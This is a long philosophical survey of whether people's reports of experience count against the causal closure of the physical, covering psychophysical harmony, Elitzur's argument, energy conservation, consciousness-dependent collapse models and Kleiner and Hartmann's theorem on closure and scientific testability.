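Suppose epiphenomenalists are right that Alice can know she is sad, and write about it, even though her sadness has no physical effects. If the laws connecting brains with experience had been different, she might have typed the same paper while feeling cheerful or feeling nothing. It then looks like luck that her paper is true. This may be evidence against epiphenomenalism, though it does not refute it, since lucky things happen. So someone who thinks Elitzur's proof fails can still ask whether people's reports make closure less likely.

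### The debunking argument

A debunking argument starts from how people come to hold a belief and concludes that they have no justification for it. Some atheists argue, for example, that there is an explanation of belief in God that involves no gods, and that the belief is therefore unjustified. Chalmers formulated an argument of this kind about experience in his 2018 paper on the meta-problem:

1. People's beliefs about experience have a correct explanation that is independent of experience.
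2. If they have such an explanation, they are not justified.
3. Therefore, people's beliefs about experience are not justified.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion is likely to become an illusionist. But someone who is sure that her beliefs about experience are justified can reject the conclusion and, on that basis, the first premise. That would give her a reason to think that experience helps to produce her beliefs about it, but not that experience is non-physical.

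Whether true reports would be a coincidence depends largely on what it means for an explanation of them to be independent of experience. Chalmers calls an explanation descriptively independent if it doesn't mention experience, as any solution to the meta-problem will be. He calls it modally independent if the process it describes could have taken place without experience. People who think zombies are possible will accept that such a solution is modally independent too.

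Chalmers uses beliefs about tables to show that neither kind of independence makes the second premise plausible. A neuroscientist could explain someone's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing her brain without mentioning the table. The same brain activity could also occur with no table there. The belief is still well founded if a table caused it. The second premise is plausible only if experience does not cause any part of the process that produces our reports, and that process does not consist of experience.

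Solving the meta-problem would not show that true reports are a coincidence. An interactionist can say that experience causes part of the process that produces our reports, and a physicalist can say that experience is part of that process. Epiphenomenalists can say neither, so they need one of Chalmers's other replies, that the experience is part of the belief or that acquaintance with the experience justifies the belief.

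Chalmers then gives a second argument, which avoids those two replies because it concerns what people are disposed to judge and say, and luck instead of justification. He argues that if the explanation of these dispositions is independent of experience, what people say can be true only by coincidence. Since it is not true by coincidence, it would then be false. Interactionists and physicalists can again deny that the explanation is independent of experience. Chalmers thinks that even they may feel that some luck remains, because the same structure might have existed without experience.

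### How experience fits behaviour

The apparent luck extends far beyond talk about consciousness. Chalmers imagines people whose pain and pleasure are swapped. They would say that a burn hurts when it feels pleasant, and, as Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* explains, they would also find eating agony and carry on eating. Our experience and behaviour, by contrast, generally suit each other, which philosophers call psychophysical harmony.

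Evolution does not seem to explain why our reports match our experiences. People whose pain and pleasure were swapped would survive and have children as successfully as we do, because their bodies would do the same things. Natural selection can explain why injured animals pull away, but not why pulling away goes with pain rather than pleasure, because it does not change the laws that connect brains with experience.

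Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, distinguish two kinds of fit. In normative harmony, an experience gives someone a reason to do what her brain makes her do anyway, as when a pain gives her a reason to pull her hand away. In semantic harmony, the experience makes her words true. They illustrate semantic harmony with two machines that print words and make noises. One always crunches before it prints "HIGH" and buzzes softly before it prints "LOUD". The other makes a high noise before "HIGH" and a loud noise before "LOUD". In either machine, a common cause would explain why each noise goes with a particular word. Nothing more needs explaining in the first machine, but in the second, the common cause wouldn't explain why the words describe the noises.

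Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, doubts that the mere possibility of brain processes without experience makes it lucky that our reports match our experiences. Suppose that experiences are identical with certain carbon-based brain states. Creatures with silicon brains could then perform the same computations and say the same things without having experiences in this sense. But if their silicon states served them just as well, it would be unremarkable that our states are carbon-based.

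Luck can also remain even if zombies are impossible. Some physicalists think that brain states necessitate experiences but are distinct from them. On that view, it is still striking that each brain state comes with an experience that suits what the state does. Pautz concludes that the puzzle depends on three assumptions: that experiences are distinct from physical and functional states, that they give people reasons by their very nature, and that closure is true. He admits that he has no good solution.

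### Whether causes remove the luck

Cutter and Crummett argue that interactionists can't explain why the words "that hurts" fit the feeling just by saying that pain causes them. A cause need not resemble its effect. If noises influenced what a machine printed, high notes might favour words near the end of the alphabet, and loud ones might lead to longer strings of text. The text would depend on the noises without describing them. Similarly, under different laws, pleasure might have caused people to pull their hands out of fires and say "that hurts".

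An interactionist could propose a law that each experience causes whatever response is most appropriate to it. Saad suggested such a law in 2019, but raised two difficulties with it in *Harmony in a panpsychist world* (2022). Physics may show that the law is false, and it remains unexplained why this law holds when so many others would have produced no harmony between experiences and responses.

In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch argues that the effects of pain do not depend on such a law. We can conceive of billiard balls passing through one another, but she thinks we cannot conceive of pain making someone try to get more of it in the absence of other motives.

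Mørch's argument is strongest for the link between pain and trying to avoid it. She concedes that someone's efforts to avoid pain might never move their hand. Cutter and Crummett add that it is coherent to suppose that a pain directly puts out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch would probably connect trying to movement through a Russellian form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. In this form, physical properties are relations between experiences. She is also less confident about bafflement. She finds it hard, but not as clearly impossible, to conceive of someone attending to an experience without coming to believe that it exists.

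Physicalists can say that pain is the state that makes people cry out, so there are not two things to fit together. Cutter and Crummett answer that physicalism alone does not settle which state pain is. For all anyone could know before investigating, pain might have been a state that makes people seek out its cause. A physicalist can specify the right state in her theory, which will then predict the fit perfectly, but this more specific theory was less likely to be true to begin with. They cite Chalmers's *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020) for the related view that identities that happen to be harmonious may themselves need explaining.

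Pautz thinks identity theorists can avoid treating it as a coincidence that people avoid bad sensations if they hold that a pain is bad only because people want it to stop. A tendency to avoid a sensation would then be most of what its badness amounts to. Pautz himself finds this view incredible. Cutter and Crummett object that a mind with no body would still be in a bad state if its experience were exactly like a torture victim's. This example is unlikely to persuade identity theorists, who think that nothing can be in pain without a brain state.

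### An illustration with numbers

Bayes's rule describes how evidence should change confidence in competing views. The evidence here is that people's ordinary reports match their experience. For example, they mostly say "that hurts" when something hurts. This evidence cannot include the truth of Alice's claim that sadness is more than a brain process, because physicalists think that claim is false.

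The evidence also has to be the match between our reports and our experiences, not just the reports. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that every main position on the hard problem can account for reports of being baffled by consciousness, and that nobody can tell which account is right without already taking a position. If so, the reports alone favour none of them. Each person can check the match only in her own case, and only if she is aware of her experience in a way that does not depend on her words, because people whose pain and pleasure were swapped would also say that everything matched.

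The following figures are invented, to show how the reasoning works. Suppose someone is equally confident in three views: that experience is inert (epiphenomenalism), that it is non-physical and makes a difference to what the body does (interaction), and that it is physical. For each view,

P(view | match) = P(match | view) × P(view) / P(match)

Suppose the three views start out equally likely, and the chance of a match is 2% if experience is inert and 50% on each of the other two views. The overall chance of a match is then (0.02 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.34. After a match, confidence in inert experience falls from 33% to (0.02 / 3) / 0.34, or about 2%. Closure is true on the inert view and one of the others, so confidence in closure falls from 67% to 51%.

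Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance of a match (inert / interaction / physical) | Inert afterwards | Interaction afterwards | Physical afterwards | Closure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind of causal role makes a match likely | 2% / 50% / 50% | 2% | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| Identity makes it much likelier than interaction does | 2% / 10% / 90% | 2% | 10% | 88% | 90% |
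| Interaction makes it much likelier than identity does | 2% / 90% / 10% | 2% | 88% | 10% | 12% |
| The match is equally lucky on every view | 2% / 2% / 2% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Laws for inert experience often produce a match | 25% / 50% / 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Only the ratios between the chances matter, so the results in the fourth row would be the same if each chance were 90%. Pautz's identity theorist would choose something like the second row, and an interactionist with Saad's law would choose something like the third. Cutter and Crummett's arguments support the fourth row, unless there is a designer. The third row is hard to justify for interactionism in general, since most of the laws by which experience might act on the brain would not produce a match.

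### Whether a simple law is enough

An epiphenomenalist may object that 2% is too low, because the match was bound to happen given the law that ties pain to the brain state that causes us to say "that hurts".

The law would explain why the same feeling always goes with the same words. But a law that always paired those words with pleasure would explain an equally regular pattern. Saad points out that if we explain harmony by a law, we have just as much reason to ask why that law holds. In the illustration, the epiphenomenalist may count only the chance that the laws are of the right kind, unless she had a reason to expect that kind.

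An epiphenomenalist could explain why our reports match our experiences if simple laws tended to produce a match. Cutter and Crummett think simple laws would tend to produce a mismatch. On their view, the simplest law would give every physical state the same experience, such as that of a buzzing noise, and a law that followed the microscopic structure of the brain would probably produce chaotic experiences.

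This is too pessimistic about slightly less simple laws. Suppose a law gives similar experiences to brain states that are similar in the ways that affect behaviour. People would then be right to say that red looks more like orange than like green, and not by accident. Using colour names correctly requires even less of the law, since, as Cutter and Crummett accept, "red" would presumably mean whatever quality red things gave people. But such a law might still swap pain with pleasure, since the swap could preserve all the similarities. So a simple law could make much of the match between reports and experience unsurprising without explaining why pain feels bad.

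Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, asks why the laws linking matter with experience apply to states that the universe actually contains, so that there is any experience at all. A simple law could have applied only to a kind of matter that does not exist.

Some philosophers try to make the harmony less of a coincidence by making further claims about the world. Cutter and Crummett argue that a good God would have had reason to choose harmonious laws. Saad suggests that if nearly everything is conscious, and different laws govern the experience of rocks, stars and animals, it is less surprising that one of these laws is harmonious.

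Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, supposes that very many possible worlds exist and that the course of experience differs among them. On this view, only minds whose experience seems complete and accurate could take scientific arguments seriously, so it is unsurprising that the minds discussing harmony seem to have it. This explanation works better for seeing than for pain. Cutter and Crummett argue that creatures with pain and pleasure swapped could still be observers. All three proposals are compatible with inert experience and with closure, but each needs a very large claim to explain the match.

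### Inert experience or closure

Saad thinks harmony is no special problem for epiphenomenalists, because everyone has to explain why the right experiences go with the right behaviour. That seems correct about which experience goes with which behaviour, but epiphenomenalists also have to explain why experience accompanies the processes that produce talk about it. If experience has no effects, the laws could have tied Alice's sadness to her liver while her brain went on typing about sadness. If her sadness helps to cause the typing, it must be connected with her brain somehow, and if it is part of the process that causes the typing, it is present wherever that process occurs. This is a reason to think a match is less likely if experience has no effects, but it doesn't support 2% in particular.

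In the first row of the table, the same reasoning counts against closure only because it counts against epiphenomenalism, and it does not favor interaction over physicalism. Someone who began with 10% confidence in epiphenomenalism, 20% in interaction and 70% in physicalism would, on the same assumptions, lower her confidence in closure only from 80% to 78%.

To make a stronger case against closure, an interactionist would have to show that reports are more likely to match experience if experience is non-physical and acts on the brain than if it is physical. Saad's law would have that result, but the interactionist would first need a reason to believe it. Mørch's view that pain by its nature makes people try to avoid it is more promising, but she would probably combine it with Russellian panpsychism, which requires no exceptions to the known laws of physics.

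## The evidence for closure apart from reports

People who accept the argument from reports give up closure to keep the argument's other premises. Whether they should depends on how much evidence there is for closure. If philosophers accept it mostly out of habit, Alice's paper might be reason enough to drop it. If scientists have established it about as firmly as the existence of atoms, it makes more sense to look for the mistake among the other premises.

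### Forces that physiologists did not find

Papineau points out that from Newton's time until the twentieth century, scientists did not believe in closure. Besides impact and gravity, they were willing to consider special chemical and magnetic forces, vital forces in living things, and mental forces as causes of motion. Papineau thinks that opinion changed only in the middle of the twentieth century, when physiologists worked out in detail how neurons function electrically and chemically.

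In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb sets out two arguments that Papineau drew from this history in 2001. The first is that forces that seemed special have generally turned out to come from a few basic physical forces that all conserve energy, so mental forces probably would too. The second is that mental forces should leave some trace in the body, but physiologists have studied the body closely and found none.

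The history may be less tidy than this. The blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* describes parts of Papineau's account as speculative. But a commenter who had been researching vitalism, the belief in special forces of life, supported what Papineau wrote about the conservation of energy. Nineteenth-century scientists thought that all kinds of energy, including vital energy, could turn into one another, and only later concluded that vital energy did not exist.

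The failure to find vital forces is strong evidence against them, because biologists can now explain growth and digestion without them. The case against mental forces is less complete, since nobody has traced how a whole brain produces a sentence about sadness. Physiologists also assume that the events they study have electrical and chemical causes, so they might dismiss a small unexplained variation as noise. But Koksvik goes too far in concluding that there is no credible evidence for closure. Physiologists have examined neurons and their connections in great detail, so an interactionist has to say that experience acts where they have not looked or too weakly for them to notice.

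### The physics of ordinary matter

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll starts from particles. Brains consist of electrons, protons and neutrons, which interact through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. The Core Theory describes all of these by combining the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak gravitational fields. It leaves out dark matter and the big bang, but Carroll argues that it covers everything in ordinary human life. Given the complete state of a brain, the theory's equations determine how that state will change, except for the randomness of quantum measurements.

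Experiments have confirmed the theory for interactions in which particles exchange up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical reactions in the body involve less than 10² electronvolts. For the theory to fail in brains because of the energies involved, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of more than a billion. Carroll argues that an undiscovered force would not help the interactionist either, because experimenters would already have detected any force that affected electrons strongly enough to influence a neuron.

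He then considers changes interactionists might make, such as supposing that electrons have moods. Physicists calculate how often electrons scatter off each other by adding up contributions from every state an electron can be in. The calculations match experiments if an electron has two possible spin states. If it could also be happy or sad, the calculations would give different results. So either all electrons are in the same mood, which makes no difference to what they do, or mental states do not obey the rules that physicists apply to every other property.

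Carroll admits that existing data do not rule out new laws that apply only in complex matter, because particle physicists usually study a few particles at a time. But he thinks such laws are very unlikely. In the Core Theory, what happens to a field at a point depends only on conditions at that point, so an electron follows the same equations in a rock as in a brain. A law that depended on whether the surrounding brain was conscious would break this rule. A brain is also not an extreme environment, because its roughly 10²⁷ particles are so far apart by the standards of particle physics that it is almost empty space.

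This is strong evidence that complexity alone does not change how electrons behave. Elitzur could reply that he expects a change because someone is having an experience, which collider experiments do not include. Horowitz similarly argues in *The Law of Conservation of Mass and Energy Is Unwarranted* that scientists have evidence for the conservation of energy only from interactions between physical things. But conscious animals are made of the same atoms as everything else, and drugs and electric currents affect their nerves in ways that physiologists can largely explain. Carroll's argument does not prove closure, but it shows that an exception would require revising well-tested physics.

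Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, replies to Carroll that physical reality could have mental aspects without any change to the known laws. If so, Carroll's evidence does not count against every view on which mind is fundamental. But Elitzur's argument requires experience to have effects that those laws do not predict.

### Whether acting on matter takes energy

Elitzur thinks that conservation laws establish closure. He argues that if anything non-physical affects a physical process, energy or some other conserved quantity must change when it should not. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* gives an everyday example. If the deliciousness of pizza is a quale, and it makes someone take a second helping that her body would not otherwise have taken, then by this argument her taking it violates a conservation law.

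Conservation laws do not imply closure by themselves, because they do not specify which kinds of energy exist. A conserved mental energy would be consistent with them, so Papineau needed his historical arguments to rule it out. Montero argues that the conservation law adds nothing to the case for physicalism, because the other premises of the argument already exclude interactionism. Koksvik thinks the law is relevant, but also that some useful and well-supported versions of it allow interaction.

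Gibb finds two further assumptions in Papineau's argument. One is that nothing can redistribute energy or momentum in a system without supplying some. The other is that something non-physical could affect a physical system only by changing or redistributing its energy or momentum. She rejects the second and proposes that mental events are "double preventers", which enable a movement by stopping something that would have prevented it. For example, a phone call that distracts a guard who was about to catch a thief makes the theft possible without acting on the thief.

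But if Alice's sadness stops a brain process that would otherwise have blocked her typing, that process must develop differently than it would have without the sadness. Gibb distinguishes enabling a movement from causing it, but a physicist who predicted the process from its physical state alone would still seem to get the wrong answer.

### Why conservation holds locally and under conditions

Physicists now apply the conservation of energy to each region separately, rather than to the universe as a whole. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, compare energy to the people in a room where nobody is born or dies, so their number changes only when someone enters or leaves. Likewise, the energy in a region, such as the inside of a skull, changes only by the amount that flows across its boundary.

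In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that if the laws for a system are the same at all times, its energy is conserved, and if they are the same at all places, its momentum is conserved. The converse is also true, so energy is not conserved where the laws vary with time.

Cucu and Pitts work through a simple example to answer a suggestion by Lowe, who thought that the mind might influence the brain by slightly changing the constants of nature, without creating energy. They consider a field that has one value, φ, at each point on a line and at each moment, and whose behaviour depends on a quantity k. Let u be the density of energy at a point and s the flow of energy along the line. If k can vary, then

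∂u/∂t + ∂s/∂x = ½ φ² ∂k/∂t

The left-hand side is the rate at which energy appears at a point without having flowed there. If k does not change with time, the right-hand side is zero and no energy appears or disappears. If a mind changes k, energy usually appears or disappears, which Lowe hoped to avoid. But energy is still conserved wherever k is not changing.

Elitzur is right that an effect of qualia would break energy conservation, at least if we leave quantum physics aside. If a woman's experience made her raise her arm, it would act in her brain but not on the Moon, and today but not a century ago, so the laws for her brain would depend on time and place. Some dualists reply that the mind only moves energy around, or that it takes energy from one place and puts the same amount somewhere else. Cucu and Pitts show that neither reply works, because either action would still single out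 particular times and places.

However, little else in physics would have to change. Energy would still be conserved in refrigerators and stars, and engineers could work as before. They already deal with systems that gain energy from outside, such as a swing that a parent is pushing. The parent loses the energy that the swing gains, whereas an experience presumably has no energy to lose, so the comparison shows only that the mathematics can handle an outside influence.

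In *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, Pitts (2019) concludes that the traditional conservation objection to non-physical causes, which Leibniz raised in the 1690s, begs the question. Anyone who is certain that energy is conserved in brains, without having examined any, has already assumed that nothing non-physical acts there.

Cucu and Pitts say that without some argument for interactionism, making an exception to energy conservation for the brain would be as unreasonable as making one for Venus, though they think interactionists do have arguments. Elitzur argues from reports, so how seriously to take his exception for the brain depends on how good that argument is. The conservation law cannot refute the argument, but someone who finds it inconclusive has good reason to expect energy to be conserved in brains too.

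General relativity may be a bigger problem for interactionists. Some of them have argued that energy is not really conserved in Einstein's theory, so there is no conservation law for the mind to break. Pitts replies that the theory makes it harder for minds to act on bodies. In the simplest case, where the mind's influence is a single number at each point in space and time, the equations require this number to be the same everywhere and always. A human mind could meet this requirement only by having no influence. Pitts does not claim that the simplest case is typical.

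### Maxwell's demon in the brain

Eccles and others hoped to avoid the energy problem by having the mind act through chance quantum events. Elitzur replies that they must still reconcile this with the second law of thermodynamics, under which a system's entropy, roughly its disorder, does not decrease unless entropy increases at least as much elsewhere.

He argues that the influence of qualia on these events would have to be either random or systematic. If it were random, it would not explain behaviour, because the look of red has to affect someone the same way each time she picks a red rose. If it were systematic, it would impose order on a random process, like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. Doing this without using energy would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

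Elitzur seems right that a consistent influence would conflict with the usual quantum probabilities, but the conflict could be very small. At body temperature, producing as much order as a choice between two equally likely outcomes normally takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain uses about 20 joules every second, so even a billion such choices a second would make no measurable difference to the heat it gives off. The second law is also statistical. It depends on particles following their usual probabilities, and the interactionist denies that some particles in the brain do so. Elitzur also notes that physics already contains paradoxes that may require a revolution.

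### Models that give up closure

Kleiner quotes the philosopher Robert Bishop, who wrote in 2005, "Physics itself does not imply its own causal closure". Kleiner adds that working physicists do not assume the known laws are complete, since many are trying to modify those laws to account for dark matter or quantum gravity. Carroll can agree, because he claims only that the laws of everyday matter are known. But closure is then a generalisation from the success of physics rather than one of its laws, so someone can propose laws that violate it and see whether experiments rule them out.

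Some proposals of this kind concern quantum collapse. Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. When someone measures its position, they find it in one place. Collapse is the change from the combination to a single outcome, and physicists disagree about whether and when it happens. In objective-collapse theories, it is a physical process that occurs whether or not anyone is looking.

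Kobi Kremnizer and André Ranchin combined a theory of this type with an early version of integrated information theory. Kleiner describes their model, in which ρ is the state of a quantum system and Φ(ρ) measures how far the whole state differs from the states of its parts taken separately. The model treats Φ as the degree of consciousness. With H for the system's energy and C for the terms that produce collapse, the state changes according to

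∂ρ/∂t = −(i/ħ)[H, ρ] + Σ h(Φ(ρ)) C(ρ)

The first term is ordinary quantum theory. The functions h are zero when Φ is zero, so a system with no consciousness behaves as ordinary quantum theory predicts. Otherwise, the rate of collapse depends on Φ, whereas in most other theories of this type it depends on mass or the number of particles. So two systems with the same mass and number of particles could lose their superpositions at different rates if one integrates more information than the other.

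Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen have also combined integrated information theory with collapse. They found that the simplest version, in which consciousness can never be in a superposition, fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which measuring a quantum system often enough can stop it from changing. If consciousness immediately collapsed every superposition of sleeping and waking, nobody would ever wake up. In the versions that avoid this problem, such superpositions can exist for a while and collapse gradually.

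Experiments have ruled out some other collapse theories. Physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy looked for the X-rays that a gravity-related form of collapse should make matter emit, and their result excluded the simplest version. But results from a detector with a low Φ are little evidence about a form of collapse that depends on Φ. Kremnizer and Ranchin can also make their model fit existing experiments by choosing small enough values for h, so further null results would only limit how strong the effect could be. Chalmers and McQueen suggest testing versions of their theory with quantum computers. An experimenter could prepare two superpositions that differ mainly in Φ and check whether one collapses faster.

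### Choosing a report without writing it

Suppose that one of these models is true, and Alice's brain is in a superposition of two states. One leads her to type "My sadness is more than a brain process", and the other leads her to type "I should buy milk". Her experience makes the superposition collapse, and she types the sentence about sadness, so the experience has affected a physical event. But the brain's ordinary quantum evolution produced both sentences, including the claim about sadness. If collapse follows the usual probabilities, her experience did not make that sentence any more likely.

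This kind of influence is too weak for Elitzur's purposes. He thinks Alice writes about qualia because she has them, whereas here her qualia only help determine which of the available sentences she types.

A stronger model could change the probabilities. In quantum theory, the probability of an outcome a is |ψ_a|², where ψ_a is a number that the quantum state assigns to that outcome. Carroll considers replacing this rule with one in which a mental aspect of the situation, M_a, also matters:

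p(a) = f(ψ_a, M_a)

Sadness could then make Alice more likely to write about sadness. But Carroll points out that a serious theory would have to specify what M_a is, how it changes and what the function f is. It would also have to explain why sadness favours sentences that describe it correctly, rather than, say, sentences with more vowels. The rule would have to apply in brains without showing up in the experiments that have so far confirmed the usual probabilities.

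Even a successful test would not show that experience caused the collapse. Φ can be calculated from a system's physical state, so if collapse turned out to depend on Φ, a physicalist could accept the equation as a new physical law without accepting that Φ measures consciousness. Carroll makes a similar point about any mental state that the physical state fixes. If a physical state always leads to a certain mental state, which always leads to certain behaviour, we can predict the behaviour from the physical state alone. In Kleiner's terms, the model leaves the physical open relative to ordinary quantum theory, but closed relative to a new theory that includes Φ-dependent collapse.

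### What could test closure in the brain

The most obvious test of closure would be to look for missing or extra energy in a brain. Cucu and Pitts doubt that this would ever be worthwhile, because researchers could check conservation only indirectly, by calculating it from the derivatives of another function. A discrepancy could also have an undetected physical cause. Around 1930, energy seemed to disappear in a type of radioactive decay, and Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an undetected particle was carrying it away. Experimenters found the particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Neuroscientists who found extra energy in a brain would rightly look for a physical source first.

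It would be more practical to trace the physical causes of a voluntary movement and see whether any are missing. Cucu thinks neuroscientists' work on such movements suggests a conspicuous gap that an immaterial mind might fill. But neuroscientists may not yet have found all the physical causes. Froese (2024), in *Irruption and Absorption*, proposes treating the mind as an unobservable influence on the body and links its effects to neural entropy, roughly how unpredictable neural activity is. Unpredictable activity has many ordinary sources, though, so a neuroscientist would have to rule these out.

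Chalmers's idea of simulating a brain would be a more direct test, provided that the engineers took two precautions. First, they would have to build the simulation from the physics of the molecules. If they instead adjusted it until it matched recordings of a living brain, any effect that experience had on those recordings would become part of the simulation. Second, they should start from Alice's brain as it was before she was first puzzled, and give the simulation the same surroundings and conversations that she had. If experience helped to form her memories of being puzzled, a copy of her brain as it is now would contain those memories and might write her paper even if closure is false.

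If this simulation became puzzled about sadness, Elitzur would have to give up his claim that physical processes alone cannot produce reports of bafflement. If it talked normally about the weather but never found experience puzzling, that would be much better evidence for his claim than Alice's paper. The engineers would first suspect that they had left something out, such as a hormone or a type of cell. They could then compare the simulation with a living brain, neuron by neuron, to find where the two first differed. If Elitzur is right, they would find a difference that depends on experience and has no physical explanation. Showing this would be difficult, because conscious and unconscious brains also differ physically in many ways, and the engineers would have to rule out each of these as the cause.

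## Whether closure leaves experience open to scientific study

Researchers who test theories of consciousness rely on volunteers' reports, such as key presses or descriptions of what they saw, which they compare with recordings of brain activity. Kleiner argues that nobody can consistently do this while assuming closure, because if closure were true, nobody could learn anything about experience from reports, and a science of consciousness would be impossible. He does not call closure false, and he rejects Elitzur's refutation of it.

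### A telephone call about coffee

Suppose a volunteer smells two cups of coffee and telephones a colleague to say that they smell alike. Kleiner describes such cases with four quantities. Here q is a property of her experience, the likeness of the two smells, and m1 is the message she forms about it. The state of the telephone line is c, and m2 is the message her colleague receives. The argument runs as follows:

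1. A science of consciousness is possible only if scientists can communicate about experience, at least to some extent.
2. The volunteer and her colleague can communicate about her experience only if m2 can depend on q.
3. The colleague has only the signal on the line to go on, so m2 can depend on q only through c.
4. The line is physical. If closure is true, physical laws alone settle its state, so c cannot depend on q.
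5. Therefore, if closure is true, a science of consciousness is impossible.

Kleiner says that one quantity depends on another if, according to some model of the situation, changing the second can change the first. He does not claim that his argument is a complete formal one, and says that someone still needs to check its steps for hidden assumptions.

He applies the same reasoning to laboratory data. Suppose scientists run an experiment to decide between two rival laws about which brain processes go with which experiences, and store the results on a computer. If physical laws alone determine the state of the computer, the results would be the same whichever law was true.

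One might reply that the scientists who read the results also have experiences, so what the results mean to them may depend on which law is true. Kleiner doubts that this helps, since it is unclear how anyone could infer the law from that meaning.

### Whether the telephone line can depend on experience

Kleiner's formal definition of closure, D|_P = D_P, requires only that adding experience to a physical theory leave the possible physical histories unchanged. Suppose a very small physical theory allows only two histories. In one, coffee molecules reach the volunteer's nose and she says "coffee" into the telephone. In the other, no molecules arrive and she says "nothing". We then add a law that she smells coffee in the first history and nothing in the second. Removing the smells gives back the same two histories, so the physical is closed in this model. But the signal on the line varies with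 her experience, since it carries the word "coffee" exactly when she smells coffee.

Kleiner would answer that by "depend" he means more than that two things vary together. The dependence must follow from the laws of the model, although he leaves open which possible situations we should compare to find it. If we compare the two histories, the signal depends on the smell. If we instead keep the physical history fixed and change the law so that the same brain process goes with the smell of oranges, she still says "coffee", so the signal does not depend on the smell.

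The argument therefore needs the claim that people can communicate about an experience only if it has its own effect on what they say. Epiphenomenalists such as Robinson deny this, and they also deny that a report can convey knowledge of an experience only if the experience caused it. If they are right, a science of consciousness can accept closure, provided that brains and experiences are reliably connected.

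Physicalists can answer more simply that if the smell of coffee is a process in the volunteer's brain, it helps to produce her words, and the signal depends on it in every sense. Kleiner denies this on the grounds that the physical theory does not include qualia, which amounts to the non-identity premise. But his definition of qualia does not imply that premise. He defines them as aspects of experience that researchers have no reasonable way to identify as the same in two people, and he allows that this may result from how people's brains are built.

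Kleiner and Ludwig set a weaker requirement in their later paper on artificial intelligence. They consider an experiment in which a volunteer presses a button to show whether she consciously saw an image. The experiment can support a theory of consciousness only if the theory allows the button press to depend on whether she consciously saw the image. They stress that this condition does not require experience to be non-physical. A theory that identifies consciousness with a particular cognitive function of the brain can meet it.

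They compare experience to temperature in an electrical circuit. Circuit theory relates voltage, current and resistance without mentioning temperature, but heating a resistor changes its resistance and so affects the voltage. Temperature is still physical even though circuit theory leaves it out. Experience could similarly be missing from the usual descriptions of the brain and still be one of the physical causes of a report. So even if reports must depend on experience, that does not by itself count against closure.

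### Two theories and one hard disk

In *The Closure of the Physical is Unscientific*, Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) also argued, without assuming that experience is non-physical, that no experiment can distinguish between two theories of consciousness that both respect closure. They revised the paper in 2023 under a milder title, *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, but kept the theorem behind this argument.

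On one definition, a theory obeys closure if it makes no changes to the physical events that natural science explains, predicts or otherwise determines. Let P_T be the physical events that a theory T is committed to, such as the firing of certain neurons, and let P_P be the events that natural science describes, now or in the future. T obeys closure if and only if every event in P_T matches an event in P_P.

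Two toy theories make the proof easier to follow. According to the front theory, people see a flash consciously when a certain process takes place at the front of the brain. According to the back theory, the process that matters is at the back. Researchers show a volunteer faint flashes, scan her brain, and ask her to press a key whenever she sees one. A computer saves the scans and key presses on a hard disk.

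The disk stores data as a pattern of tiny magnetic regions, each pointing in one of two directions. Two disks with the same pattern hold the same data. The pattern is a physical event, and natural science has only one account of it, which may leave some details to chance. Closure holds in both theories, so neither changes that account. Both therefore allow the same patterns and the same data, and we cannot tell from the disk which theory is true.

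The same holds if the researchers write their results on paper or read them aloud, because ink and sound waves are physical too. Kleiner and Hartmann call an assumption unscientific if no experiment could distinguish between any two theories that obey it. They conclude that closure is unscientific, and they apply this conclusion to identity theories, illusionism and most current theories in neuroscience.

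The proof works because closure, as they define it, is very hard to obey. Suppose a defender of the front theory predicts a burst of activity at the front of the brain whenever the volunteer presses the key, and the scans show no burst. The predicted burst is not among the events in P_P, so by this definition the front theory never obeyed closure. But its defender proposed no non-physical cause and was only wrong about what happens in the brain.

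Neuroscientists can agree that every event in the brain has a sufficient physical cause and still disagree about which events take place there, and evidence may show which of them is right. So closure in the usual sense does not imply Kleiner and Hartmann's version of it.

They partly anticipate this objection. They concede that some theories "may be wrong about what they say about physical events", and that experiments may help to show it. They reply that two theories that accept the same underlying account of physical events must agree on the results. But two theories can share the laws of physics and still disagree about the results, because nobody can yet calculate from those laws which parts of a brain will be active.

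Kleiner and Hartmann's argument would also prove too much, since two theories of how the heart pumps blood would allow the same data if both had to match everything natural science will ever establish. They say that their theorem does not apply to theories of life or temperature, and explain that rival theories of temperature would disagree about the statistics of the particles. By the same reasoning, the theorem should not apply to theories of consciousness that disagree about neurons.

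No published reply appears to address the theorem by name, though several papers on related arguments bear on it.

### What the volunteer's key press adds

The theorem does apply to theories that agree about every event in the brain. Suppose the scans show activity at the front of the brain after every flash, but at the back only when the volunteer presses the key. Defenders of both theories accept these findings. A defender of the front theory can then say, without contradicting the recorded data, that the volunteer consciously saw every flash and failed to report some of them.

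Most researchers would reject this because they assume that volunteers usually report what they see. Given this assumption, the front theory implies that activity at the front accompanies key presses, and the disk shows that it does not. The researchers have turned a disagreement about experience into one about physical events without giving up closure.

Kleiner and Hartmann could ask what justifies the assumption that reports of experience are reliable. A physicalist can answer that the experience is part of what moves the volunteer's finger to make the report. An epiphenomenalist has to say that the laws connecting brain and experience make reports reliable, which is harder to defend. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for theories on which experience has no physical effects than for those on which it is physical.

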